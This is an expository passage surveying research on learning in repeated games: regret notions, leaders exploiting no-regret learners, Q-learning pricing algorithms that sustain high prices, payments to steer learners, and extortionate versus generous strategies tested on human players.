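Arora and his coauthors also showed how to convert an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with low policy regret if the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds. The learner repeats the same move for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory and treats the block as a single round. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating then earns much more than defecting. A block of ten cooperations averages 3 a round if the previous block was cooperation and 2.7 if it was defection, while a block of ten defections averages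 1.4 or 1 in the same two cases.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, for the same reason that no program can do as well as possible against both of Powers and Shoham's opponents, one who always cooperates and one who never forgives a defection.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low policy regret and low external regret can also be incompatible. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, a learner has to cooperate nearly always to have low policy regret and defect nearly always to have low external regret. The paper also shows that the conflict goes away when both players use no-regret algorithms that respond only slightly to the last few rounds, such as multiplicative weights. But two such learners have low policy regret even while they both defect, because neither could have noticeably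 changed the other's play by behaving differently for a few rounds.

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) object that this excludes opponents who react to recent moves, and that policy regret compares the learner only with fixed moves. Their own measure, repeated policy regret, compares it with whole strategies, which can react to the opponent and change over time. Without some limits on memory and on the rate of change, no learner could keep this regret low. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, but so do two players who always defect, since defection is the best response to constant defection. Low repeated policy regret is therefore compatible with cooperation but doesn't guarantee it, though in their experiments learners that minimized it did reach more cooperative outcomes in games like the stag hunt.

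### What a leader can secure

In other games, the learner's best move depends on what the leader does, so the leader has more room to steer it. Bully committed to a single move, but *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) lets the leader commit to fixed probabilities for its moves. The Stackelberg value V is the most the leader can earn per round this way if the follower plays a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favor.

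They proved that the leader can get as close to V per round as it likes against any no-regret learner. They assume that the learner has no move that some mix of its other moves always matches or beats. The leader slightly adjusts its probabilities to make the response it wants strictly the best one for the learner. Each time the learner chooses a different response, its regret then grows by some fixed amount, so it can't do this often. The leader needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm.

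A no-regret guarantee is rather weak protection against exploitation. In the game from the previous section, where a leader chooses Up or Down, suppose the follower gets 2 for playing Right against Up, 1 for playing Left against Down, and 0 otherwise. A leader that always plays Up earns 3. If it plays Up in slightly more than a third of rounds, Right is still the follower's best response, and the leader earns almost 3.67. The follower's payoff drops from 2 to about 0.67, which is no more than it could have guaranteed itself and less than the 1 it would get in the one-shot equilibrium.

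A leader cannot do better than V, apart from an amount per round that shrinks to zero, if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number or if the learner has only two moves. The prisoner's dilemma falls under the two-move result, with V = P. But when the learner has three moves, a leader can sometimes do much better. Deng and colleagues prove this for mean-based learners, which rarely play a move whose running total is far behind another's. Multiplicative weights is one of these. Their example is the following game, with the leader's payoff first. (They use a number that shrinks toward zero in place of 0.1.)

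| Leader's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, so the best payoff the leader can get by committing is 0.

Suppose the leader plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. Halfway through, the learner's running totals are 500 for Left, −5,000 for Middle and 0 for Right, so it is playing Left. Each round of Bottom lowers Left's total by 1 and raises Middle's by 1. After about 500 rounds of Bottom, Left's total falls below Right's, while Middle's stays below Right's until the end of the game. The learner therefore plays Right for roughly the last 4,500 rounds. The leader earns 2 in each of them, which averages about 0.9 a round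 over the whole game.

The learner ends with a total of 0. Its external regret is also 0, because no single move would have earned more over all 10,000 rounds. Yet in the 4,500 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 1 per round.

Swap regret includes that loss. For each of the learner's moves, it counts how much more the learner would have earned by switching to the best alternative in all the rounds where it played that move, then adds up these amounts. In the example, swap regret is about 4,500. For a no-swap-regret learner, this sum grows more slowly than n, and Deng and colleagues proved that no leader can get more than V per round from such a learner in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's move. Each move must be nearly a best response to the leader's average play in its group, so the leader earned no more in those rounds than if it had committed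 to that average.

When a learner has only two moves, low external regret implies low swap regret. The gain from swapping each move for the other equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second, and external regret limits both. So the leader can't get more than V from any no-regret learner with two moves.

### How hard is it to find the best plan?

Against a mean-based learner, a leader only needs to track the learner's running totals. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best way to move those totals. There is probably no efficient method that works for all games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) that, unless P = NP, no efficient program can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan. The result covers a wide class of mean-based learners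 and holds even if the leader may randomize. It extends a 2025 result by Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, which covered multiplicative weights and leaders that don't randomize.

This is a worst-case result about games with many moves, and a leader can plan by hand for a three-move game like the one above. Zero-sum games are also easy, because the leader can play its best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round and fall short of the best plan's total by no more than the learner's regret bound. It has little to win, since its winnings above the value of the game can't exceed the learner's regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, found that this surplus can still grow in proportion to √n when the learner sees its payoffs with random errors, so noise doesn't necessarily protect the learner.

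A leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs may not be able to get even V. In some games, it can find its best commitment in a reasonable number of rounds against a no-swap-regret learner but needs exponentially many against a mean-based one. A mean-based learner responds to the average of all past play, so the leader may have to play a new strategy for a very long time before it sees the learner's response to that strategy. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) shows that a leader can efficiently find a less ambitious target, a commitment that no small change would improve.

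### High prices without threats

In a market, a leader can steer a no-regret learner to an outcome that is good for both of them, though not for their customers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers with no production costs who each set a price between 0 and 1 in every round. The seller with the lower price gets all the customers, and the two split them if their prices are equal. A monopolist would charge 1, while in the equilibrium of a single round both sellers would charge close to 0. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, and the other, the leader, draws its price from the same probability distribution every round, regardless of what the learner does.

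Suppose the rival picks its price uniformly at random. If the learner charges p, it sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so its best price is 1/2. At that price, the learner earns 1/4 on average, the rival earns 1/8, and customers pay 0.375. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that any rival that does at least as well as this random pricer drives prices far above the competitive level, and that the learner always shares in the profits.

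They also computed the rival's best fixed distribution for up to 200 possible prices. Customers paid about 2/e, or 74% of the monopoly price, and the sellers shared the revenue equally. We can derive the 2/e by allowing continuous prices. Suppose the rival's price exceeds p with probability c/p for every p from c up to 1, so it charges exactly 1 with probability c. The learner then earns p × c/p = c on average at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to this distribution can make a price just below 1 its best choice. The rival then makes the sale unless it charges 1, and earns c ln(1/c) on average. This is largest at c = 1/e, where each seller earns 1/e, about 0.37.

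Economists usually distinguish collusion from other high prices by the threat of punishment that sustains it, and some price-setting Q-learners do learn to punish price cuts. Here the rival never reacts to the learner's prices. If the learner has no swap regret, the arrangement is also an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, because the learner is already playing a best response to a fixed distribution and the rival is already earning its Stackelberg value. The rival could undercut the learner's steady price and earn almost 1 a round for a while, but the learner would then lower its price too. As in Littman and Stone's games of chicken, the opponent's relearning deters deviation as a threat would.

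The high prices depend on one seller leading. When both sellers have no swap regret, prices fall to the competitive level. In this winner-take-all market, they also fall to that level when both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms. Low external regret alone does not guarantee competitive prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that two sellers with no external regret can sustain high prices in a market where customers respond more gradually to price differences.

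*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes low swap regret as a test of competitive behavior that a regulator can apply to one seller at a time, using market data. The no-regret seller would pass this test, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out that its rival would fail. Against a learner that steadily charges just under 1, the rival earns 0.37 a round when undercutting would have earned nearly 1, so the rival's regret is large.

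### Paying the learner

External regret counts a payment made in the same round as the action it rewards, but not a reward that arrives one round later. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) considers a mediator who wants the players to settle on a particular equilibrium. The mediator knows the game, watches the players and can pay them.

Their method can be applied to the stag hunt from Littman and Stone's experiments, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The mediator promises each player a small bonus α for cooperating, plus 1 more if the other player defects. Cooperating then earns 3 + α instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 + α instead of 1 if the other player defects. It is better by at least α in both cases, so by the same counting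 argument as before, each learner defects in at most regret/α rounds. The mediator rarely has to make the larger payment, because it is due only when somebody defects.

If each learner's regret over 10,000 rounds, including payments, is 200, a bonus of 0.14 keeps defections to about 14% of rounds and the average payment to at most 0.28 per player per round. Over a million rounds with a regret of 2,000, a bonus of 0.045 lowers those limits to 4.5% and 0.09. The average payment can shrink toward zero as the game gets longer, but a fixed total budget isn't enough. Zhang and Farina's team proved that under any such budget, no-regret learners could spend nearly all their time in the worse equilibrium.

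Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so small payments cannot sustain it. In every round of mutual cooperation, each learner could earn T − R = 2 more by defecting. If both cooperate for 10,000 rounds and neither's regret exceeds 200, each must have received at least 19,800 in payments, or nearly 2 a round. A longer game doesn't lower that average. Monderer and Tennenholtz observed in *K-Implementation* (2011) that promises of payment can sustain an outcome without anyone having to pay only if that outcome is an equilibrium.

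Permanent payments may still be worthwhile to someone who values the outcome enough. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, by Zhang and colleagues, derives the most that such a payer can gain and shows how the payer can approach that maximum without initially knowing the learners' payoffs. To discover a learner's payoffs, the payer continually adjusts its payments to keep the learner's total reward as low as possible. Over time, the average payments come to cancel out the payoff differences between the learner's moves, so the payer can infer those differences from the payments. Raising the payment for a move until the learner switches to it would reveal little, because a no-regret learner also responds to past payments.

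The players can also pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies people who let no-regret programs play for them and decide what their own program will pay the other. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one player could offer slightly more than 1 whenever the other cooperates. The payer's program would still defect, and the other program would learn to cooperate. The payer would end up with almost 4 a round and the other player with barely more than 1, compared with 1 each from mutual defection.

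If each player instead promised the other slightly more than 2 for cooperating, both programs would learn to cooperate. The payments would cancel out, leaving each player with 3. When both people choose their payments selfishly, the equilibria that Kolumbus and colleagues describe for the prisoner's dilemma have one-sided payments.

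## Q-learners that learn to cooperate or to keep prices high

Two selfish learners sometimes end up cooperating even though nobody leads, threatens or pays them. It helps if they remember both players' last moves, unlike Littman and Stone's Q1, which remembered only its own. A Q-learner that remembers both moves has eight table entries, one for each combination of the last outcome (CC, CD, DC or DD, own move first) and the next move. It can learn any of the 16 memory-one strategies that never randomize. When the two learners are sellers, however, cooperating means keeping prices high, so their customers pay more.

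### Three stable pairs

Two learners can settle on a pair of strategies if their tables, once correct, favor the moves they are already making in all four situations. Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, tested all 256 possible pairs for the prisoner's dilemma. For each pair, they solved for the table entries that the two strategies imply, then checked whether those entries favor the same moves as the strategies. Only three pairs passed, and in each, both players use the same strategy.

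| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | always |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | δ > (T − R)/(T − P) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger needs a discount factor above 1/2. Win-stay, lose-shift would need one above 1, which is impossible. For the donation game, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives thresholds of c/b for grim trigger and c/(b − c) for win-stay, lose-shift. With b = 2 and c = 1, the second threshold is 1, which is also impossible to exceed, so the examples below use b = 4 and c = 1, where the thresholds are 1/4 and 1/3.

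Tit-for-tat is not on the list, although two patient tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium as long as neither makes a mistake. Q-learners do make mistakes, because they explore. When mistakes happen, the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate or, as Geng and colleagues add, to always defect if the learner is impatient.

### Recovering from a mistake

Suppose two players both use win-stay, lose-shift and have been cooperating, earning 3 each. Then one defects by mistake. It gets 4, a good payoff, so it defects again in the next round. The other gets −1, a bad payoff, so it switches to defection. Both now get 0, which is also a bad payoff, so both switch back to cooperation in the following round.

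A deliberate defection has the same consequences. The defector gains T − R = 1 at once and loses R − P = 3 a round later, so defecting lowers its discounted return if 3δ > 1, which gives the threshold of 1/3. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain and the later loss are both 2, so any discounting makes the defection worthwhile.

After a defection, two grim-trigger players return to mutual cooperation only if both cooperate by accident in the same round. If each picks a random move in one round out of ten, then by Meylahn and Janssen's formula both cooperate in 2.5% of rounds and both defect in 88%. The same calculation for two win-stay, lose-shift players gives mutual cooperation in 82% of rounds. So although grim trigger is stable under a weaker condition, it produces hardly any cooperation between learners that keep exploring.

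### From mutual defection to cooperation

Constant defection is stable too, and two selfish learners usually reach it first. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can still move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Their proof assumes that both players choose their moves from one shared table of Q-values. The table initially favors defection in every situation, but some of its values for cooperation are optimistic.

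The donation game with δ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration shows how the proof works. Constant mutual defection is worth 0, constant mutual cooperation is worth 30, and alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth about 14.2. Suppose the table starts with these entries:

| Last outcome | Entry for defecting | Entry for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 12 | 10 |
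| Both cooperated | 25 | 20 |

The players start by defecting and earn nothing, so the 12 shrinks by 1% a round. After 19 rounds it is below 10, and both players cooperate. But defection still has the higher entry after mutual cooperation, so they defect again in the next round, then cooperate, and so on. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift. Each defection after mutual cooperation lowers the 25, and the fifth takes it below 20. From round 30 on, both players cooperate every time, and the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation climbs toward 30.

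This cooperation depends largely on the players sharing a table. Since both always make the same move, neither earns 4 by defecting against a cooperator, and the table is updated only with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Two learners with separate tables could make different moves. A learner whose opponent plays lose-shift does best by always defecting, which would lead it away from cooperation.

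The starting values also matter. The entry for cooperating after mutual defection must be between 0 and 14.2, and the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between 14.2 and 30. In simulations where Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of their conditions on the starting values, the players did not reach win-stay, lose-shift.

With a little exploration and a small learning rate, the learners still provably have a high probability of reaching either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift. In simulations with an exploration rate of 0.2, no run ended in cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a small neural network in place of the table, first against a random opponent and then against itself. The network learned win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

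They name the shared table as the main limitation of their proof. For learners with separate tables, the evidence comes mostly from simulations. Bertrand and colleagues cite work by Barfuss and Meylahn in which such learners kept changing strategy but played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that two Q-learners learned to cooperate through this strategy when they gave weight to past experience and the long term. Geng and colleagues found that chance helps learners leave mutual defection. Their learners update from batches of rounds, and smaller batches give noisier estimates, which sometimes lead a learner to stop defecting.

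Learners without memory can also look cooperative for a long time. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) showed in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* that in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game this phase is temporary and not an equilibrium. A long stretch of cooperation in a simulation therefore doesn't prove that the learners have reached a stable outcome.

An owner might also improve on a plain Q-learner by giving it a fixed bias toward cooperation. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, lets each player choose such a bias only for its own gain. The bias lowers the player's payoff when things are going well, but it makes long spells of mutual defection rarer and shorter, which can outweigh the loss. A very strong bias would hurt the player, because an unbiased opponent would learn that it could defect without being punished.

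### Learners that never stop exploring

A program that stops exploring may fail to detect changes in its opponent or its market. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore kept both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant, and gave each learner its own table. Such learners never settle permanently, because a long enough run of random moves can make a player look as if it were following a different strategy, and its opponent may then learn the best response to that strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measured the share of time the learners spend in each pair of strategies, rather than where they end up.

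Meylahn and Schäfer compared gaps between table entries to predict whether cooperation or defection takes up more of that time. A learner changes its move in a given situation when the lower of its two entries for that situation overtakes the higher one. They treated the narrowest gap as the weak point of each equilibrium because random fluctuations can close a narrow gap more easily than a wide one.

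With hardly any exploration, the gaps are easy to work out. Under constant defection, a single act of cooperation costs P − S. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the narrowest gap is the net cost of a deliberate defection, δ(R − P) − (T − R). The second gap is the wider one when

δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

In the donation game the right-hand side is 2c/(b − c), twice the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable. With b = 4 and c = 1 it is 2/3, and a random move in one round out of ten raises it to about 0.85. With b = 2 and c = 1 it is 2, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 1.5. Both values exceed 1, so in those games the rule predicts that defection dominates however patient the learners are.

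Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. The rule's macro F1 score, which averages accuracy for the two outcomes and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, was between 0.85 and 0.95. A perfect rule scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5.

It predicts an escape from defection better than it predicts full cooperation. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection took up less than half of all rounds, but between 0.6 and 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation took up at least half. Near the boundary, one learner often cooperated while the other defected, and each was the defector about equally often over a whole run. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared.

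The rule is a heuristic, since it ignores the size of the fluctuations in each equilibrium. It also did worse with slow learning and little exploration. With both rates at 0.025, the score was 0.82, and many of those runs had not reached steady shares after 200 million rounds.

### Sellers that remember each other's prices

Much of the interest in cooperating Q-learners comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). They simulated two sellers with a cost of 1 per unit. In every period, each seller chose one of 15 prices, and the cheaper seller attracted more customers but not all of them. Each seller was a Q-learner that remembered both sellers' last prices, so its table had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 situations. Exploration gradually fell to zero.

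In a single period, competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.93. The learners settled on prices well above the competitive one. Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The rival cut its price in response, and after a few periods both prices returned to their earlier levels. They concluded that the programs had learned to reward high prices and punish price cuts without any instruction to do so. The apparent punishment made the result important for competition policy.

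The learning took about a million periods, or more than a century at one price change an hour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) got high prices in about 50,000 periods, or six years at the same rate, with a newer kind of neural-network learner that can set any price in a range. In 36% of his simulations, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

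### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment of Calvano and colleagues with 1,024 pairs of sellers, then switched off learning and examined the finished Q-tables. The average price was about 1.775, or 0.668 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

Sellers also appeared to punish price cuts. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs then returned to their earlier pattern. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%. On average, the seller that cut its price gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterward.

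But a seller doesn't have to return to its old strategy after one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one seller's table fixed and calculated the other's best plan against it, which they could do exactly because there are only 225 situations. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the seller's actual strategy. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have earned more by changing its strategy.

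Calvano and colleagues found about half of their pairs of sellers to be in equilibrium along the path of prices they charged. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand that test, it checks whether a seller could profit by changing a single move in the situations the sellers normally reach. If no single change raised profit in any of the 225 situations, a plan of several changes couldn't raise it either. But if only the usual situations are checked, a seller could still profit from a plan that moves to unusual ones and exploits the rival's mistakes there. Frick's 36% also refers to one-period price cuts, so it doesn't rule out profitable longer plans.

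Several further tests suggest that the rival's response isn't really a punishment:

- **Price increases:** when the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival lowered its own price in 960 pairs, much as it did after a price cut.
- **Return from anywhere:** in 914 pairs, play led back to the same prices from all 225 situations, so prices would have recovered whatever the disturbance. Pairs of random tables also returned to their earlier prices in about 70% of trials.
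- **A real punisher:** against a grim-trigger opponent that started with a high price, 77% of the sellers undercut it within four periods and set off the permanent punishment.
- **New partners:** when sellers from different pairs met, the average on the price scale fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

The table itself is large enough to hold a working punishment strategy, because the researchers built two by hand. Learning just didn't produce one.

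They attribute the high prices to exploration fading too early. As the sellers explore less, they visit fewer situations, and the entries for the others stay close to their starting values or are based on only a few visits. Prices then stay high because neither seller tries the deviations that would raise its profit. In a further test with the same amount of training, increasing the number of prices from 15 to 200 spread the sellers' experience more thinly, and the average on the price scale fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

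This is strong evidence against the claim that punishment makes the high prices an equilibrium, though Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the rival's response makes the simplest price cut unprofitable. Their best plan assumes full knowledge of a rival that no longer learns, and a real competitor wouldn't have that knowledge. They also trained their main group for a fixed two million periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues continued until the strategies stopped changing. In five pairs trained by Calvano and colleagues' rule, the average gain from deviating was still 10.4%, so longer training seems to reduce the gain without removing it.

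### What theory allows

*Learning to Charge More*, by Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), derives high prices from the same lack of experience. Suppose all table entries start at zero and every seller happens to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. The entry for that price is then positive and all others are still zero, so the sellers keep charging it once exploration ends. They never find out that undercutting would be more profitable. Chica and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of this outcome. The argument works for any profitable price, including the competitive one, so the price the sellers get stuck at depends on chance. The paper also describes tables that amount to grim trigger, which are true equilibria when the sellers are patient.

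Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, consider equilibria in which any deviation, after any recent history, makes the deviating player strictly worse off. They proved that Q-learners will very probably stay at such an equilibrium if their tables start close enough to those of the equilibrium and their learning rates are small and keep falling. As in the folk theorem, players who are patient enough and remember enough rounds have such equilibria for nearly every pair of payoffs above a basic minimum. Q-learners could therefore sustain almost any of these outcomes, including very unequal ones.

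The theorem is compatible with the audit because it applies to learners that start close to an equilibrium and doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to bring them there. The sellers in the audit started elsewhere and, with one exception, didn't reach an equilibrium. Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners can move from defection to a cooperative equilibrium, but only in a game with two moves and with a shared table.

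### Who pays for the cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma counts only the two players' payoffs, so mutual cooperation looks like an improvement. Bertrand and colleagues note that computer scientists usually treat cooperation between learners as desirable, while economists who study sellers treat it as harmful and often illegal. The learning process may be the same in both cases. The definition of collusion in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) requires that a third party, such as the buyers, end up worse off than under competition.

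The demand formula from the pricing experiments shows roughly how large the harm is. If both sellers charge 1.775 instead of 1.473, each one's profit per potential customer rises from 0.223 to 0.322, so together they gain about 0.20. The share of potential customers who buy anything falls from 94% to 83%, and those who still buy pay more. The standard measure of consumer surplus falls by about 0.27 per potential customer, which is more than the sellers gain.

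Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had both adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly where only one had. This fits the idea that the programs have to learn together, though we can't tell from margins alone whether punishment is involved.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest that breaking up the pairs, for example by letting in a new competitor or retraining one of the programs, could bring prices down. The effect may not last, because Calvano and colleagues found that sellers with new partners partly recovered their high profits after tens of thousands of further periods of learning.

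Sivachandran and Paleja instead assume that punishment sustains the high prices. They reduce a learner's reward whenever its choice of price depends on whether the rival has just undercut it, and also steer the learners toward the competitive outcome. In their simulations, this substantially reduced collusion. But their mathematical guarantee covers only high prices that depend on punishment. A seller that charges the same high price whatever its rival does would incur no penalty.

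## Extortionate and generous strategies, tested on people

Two Q-learners can end up cooperating without either having planned it, but a player with a fixed strategy can deliberately give its opponent a reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some memory-one strategies enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. The player can choose this relationship so that the opponent does best by cooperating, while the player keeps most of the gain. A selfish learner should therefore cooperate with such a player, but in experiments many people didn't.

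### How one player can fix the line

With Axelrod's payoffs in units of ten cents, T = 50 cents, R = 30 cents, P = 10 cents and S = 0. A player cooperates with probability 9/13 (0.692) after mutual cooperation, with probability 7/13 (0.538) after defecting against a cooperator, and never after the opponent has defected. In the short notation, the player's strategy is (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0).

The table shows how the player's probability of cooperating changes after each outcome. The change is measured from 1 if the player has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected. The other columns show how many cents each player gained in that round compared with mutual defection.

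| Last round (player's move first) | Change in player's cooperation | Player's gain over P | Opponent's gain over P | Player's gain minus 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −4/13 | 20 | 20 | −40 |
| CD | −1 | −10 | 40 | −130 |
| DC | +7/13 | 40 | −10 | 70 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column is 130 times the change in cooperation. Over a long game those changes must average to zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. So the last column also averages zero, which means the player's average gain over P is three times the opponent's.

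This argument holds however the opponent plays. Press and Dyson also show that an opponent can't escape the line by remembering more rounds or by changing strategy quickly.

In general, a memory-one strategy fixes a line if there are three numbers α, β and γ such that

p(CC) − 1 = αR + βR + γ
p(CD) − 1 = αS + βT + γ
p(DC) = αT + βS + γ
p(DD) = αP + βP + γ.

The average payoffs then satisfy α × (own payoff) + β × (opponent's payoff) + γ = 0. All four probabilities must also lie between 0 and 1, which rules out many lines. Press and Dyson called these strategies "zero-determinant" because their proof uses a determinant that becomes zero under this condition.

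Setting α to zero gives the equalizer strategies, which can fix the opponent's payoff at any value from P to R. A player cannot fix its own payoff this way. But two players who both know about equalizers could agree to set each other's payoff to R, and then neither would gain by defecting.

### Extortion

The strategy in the table is extortionate. Its line passes through the point where both players earn P, and above that point the extortioner gains χ times as much as the opponent, where χ is the extortion factor, here 3. When χ = 1, as in tit-for-tat, the two payoffs are equal.

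Because the line slopes upward, the opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. The opponent earns the most by cooperating in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in a fraction f of rounds, where f = (9/13)f + (7/13)(1 − f), so f = 7/11, or about 64%. The opponent earns 30 × 7/11 = 19.1 cents a round, and the extortioner earns that plus 50 × 4/11, or 37.3 cents. Compared with mutual defection, the opponent gains 9.1 cents a round and the extortioner gains 27.3.

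A selfish learner should accept this, since mutual defection pays only 10. It can also get there from constant defection, where two selfish learners would be stuck. If it cooperates once after mutual defection and then goes back to defecting, it immediately loses 10 cents. But in the next round the extortioner cooperates with probability 7/13, which is worth 40 × 7/13 = 21.5 cents on average. Press and Dyson simulated ten gradient learners, which differed in how easily they could change each probability, against an extortioner with a factor of 5. All ten eventually gave the extortioner its highest possible payoff.

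A no-regret learner would still defect, as it does against tit-for-tat.

Like Bully and Godfather, an extortioner needs to know both players' payoffs but not how the opponent learns. It also has to resist constantly defecting against a full cooperator, which would earn it 50 cents instead of 37.3 until the opponent reacted. It can't demand too much either, because the opponent's best payoff is 13.1 cents with a factor of 10 and approaches 10 cents as the factor grows, which leaves the opponent no reason to cooperate.

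The prediction also assumes that the opponent treats the extortioner's strategy as fixed. An opponent who thinks the extortioner might change strategy can refuse to cooperate and hope for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They add that refusing is pointless if the extortioner has already set her strategy and won't change it.

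### Generosity

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied strategies whose line passes through the point where both players earn R. When payoffs fall below R, a generous player's payoff falls further than its opponent's.

One generous strategy is (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364), which always cooperates after the opponent cooperates and sometimes cooperates after the opponent defects. Against a full cooperator, both players earn 30 cents. Against a constant defector, the generous player earns 6.9 cents and the defector earns 22.3 cents, so the generous player falls three times as far short of 30 cents as the defector. The defector still earns less than it would have by cooperating.

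Cooperation is therefore the best response to both strategies, but the extortioner never earns less than its opponent (with these payoffs), while the generous player never earns more.

### Sixty students against four programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. Two programs were extortionate and two were generous, and each type had a "strong" version with a factor of 3 and a "mild" version with a factor of 1.5. The extortionate programs opened with defection and the generous ones with cooperation.

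The table compares the results that the payoff lines imply for a long game with the observed results. Payoffs are in cents per round, and the cooperation rates come from the reanalysis by McAvoy and colleagues.

| Program | Students | If the student always cooperates: student / program | If the student always defects: student / program | Students' actual cooperation | Program's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
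| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.1 / 37.3 | 10 / 10 | 29.6% | 19.2 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 25.4 / 33.1 | 10 / 10 | 39.5% | 20.8 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 30 / 30 | 15.7 / 8.6 | 64.8% | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 30 / 30 | 22.3 / 6.9 | 70.3% | 23.7 |

Strong extortion earned the least, about half of what it could have. It would have earned the most if the students had maximized their payoffs. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory guarantees, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The students averaged about 13 cents a round against strong extortion and 28 against strong generosity.

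The gap in cooperation grew during the game. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortionate programs, it rose from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing generous programs.

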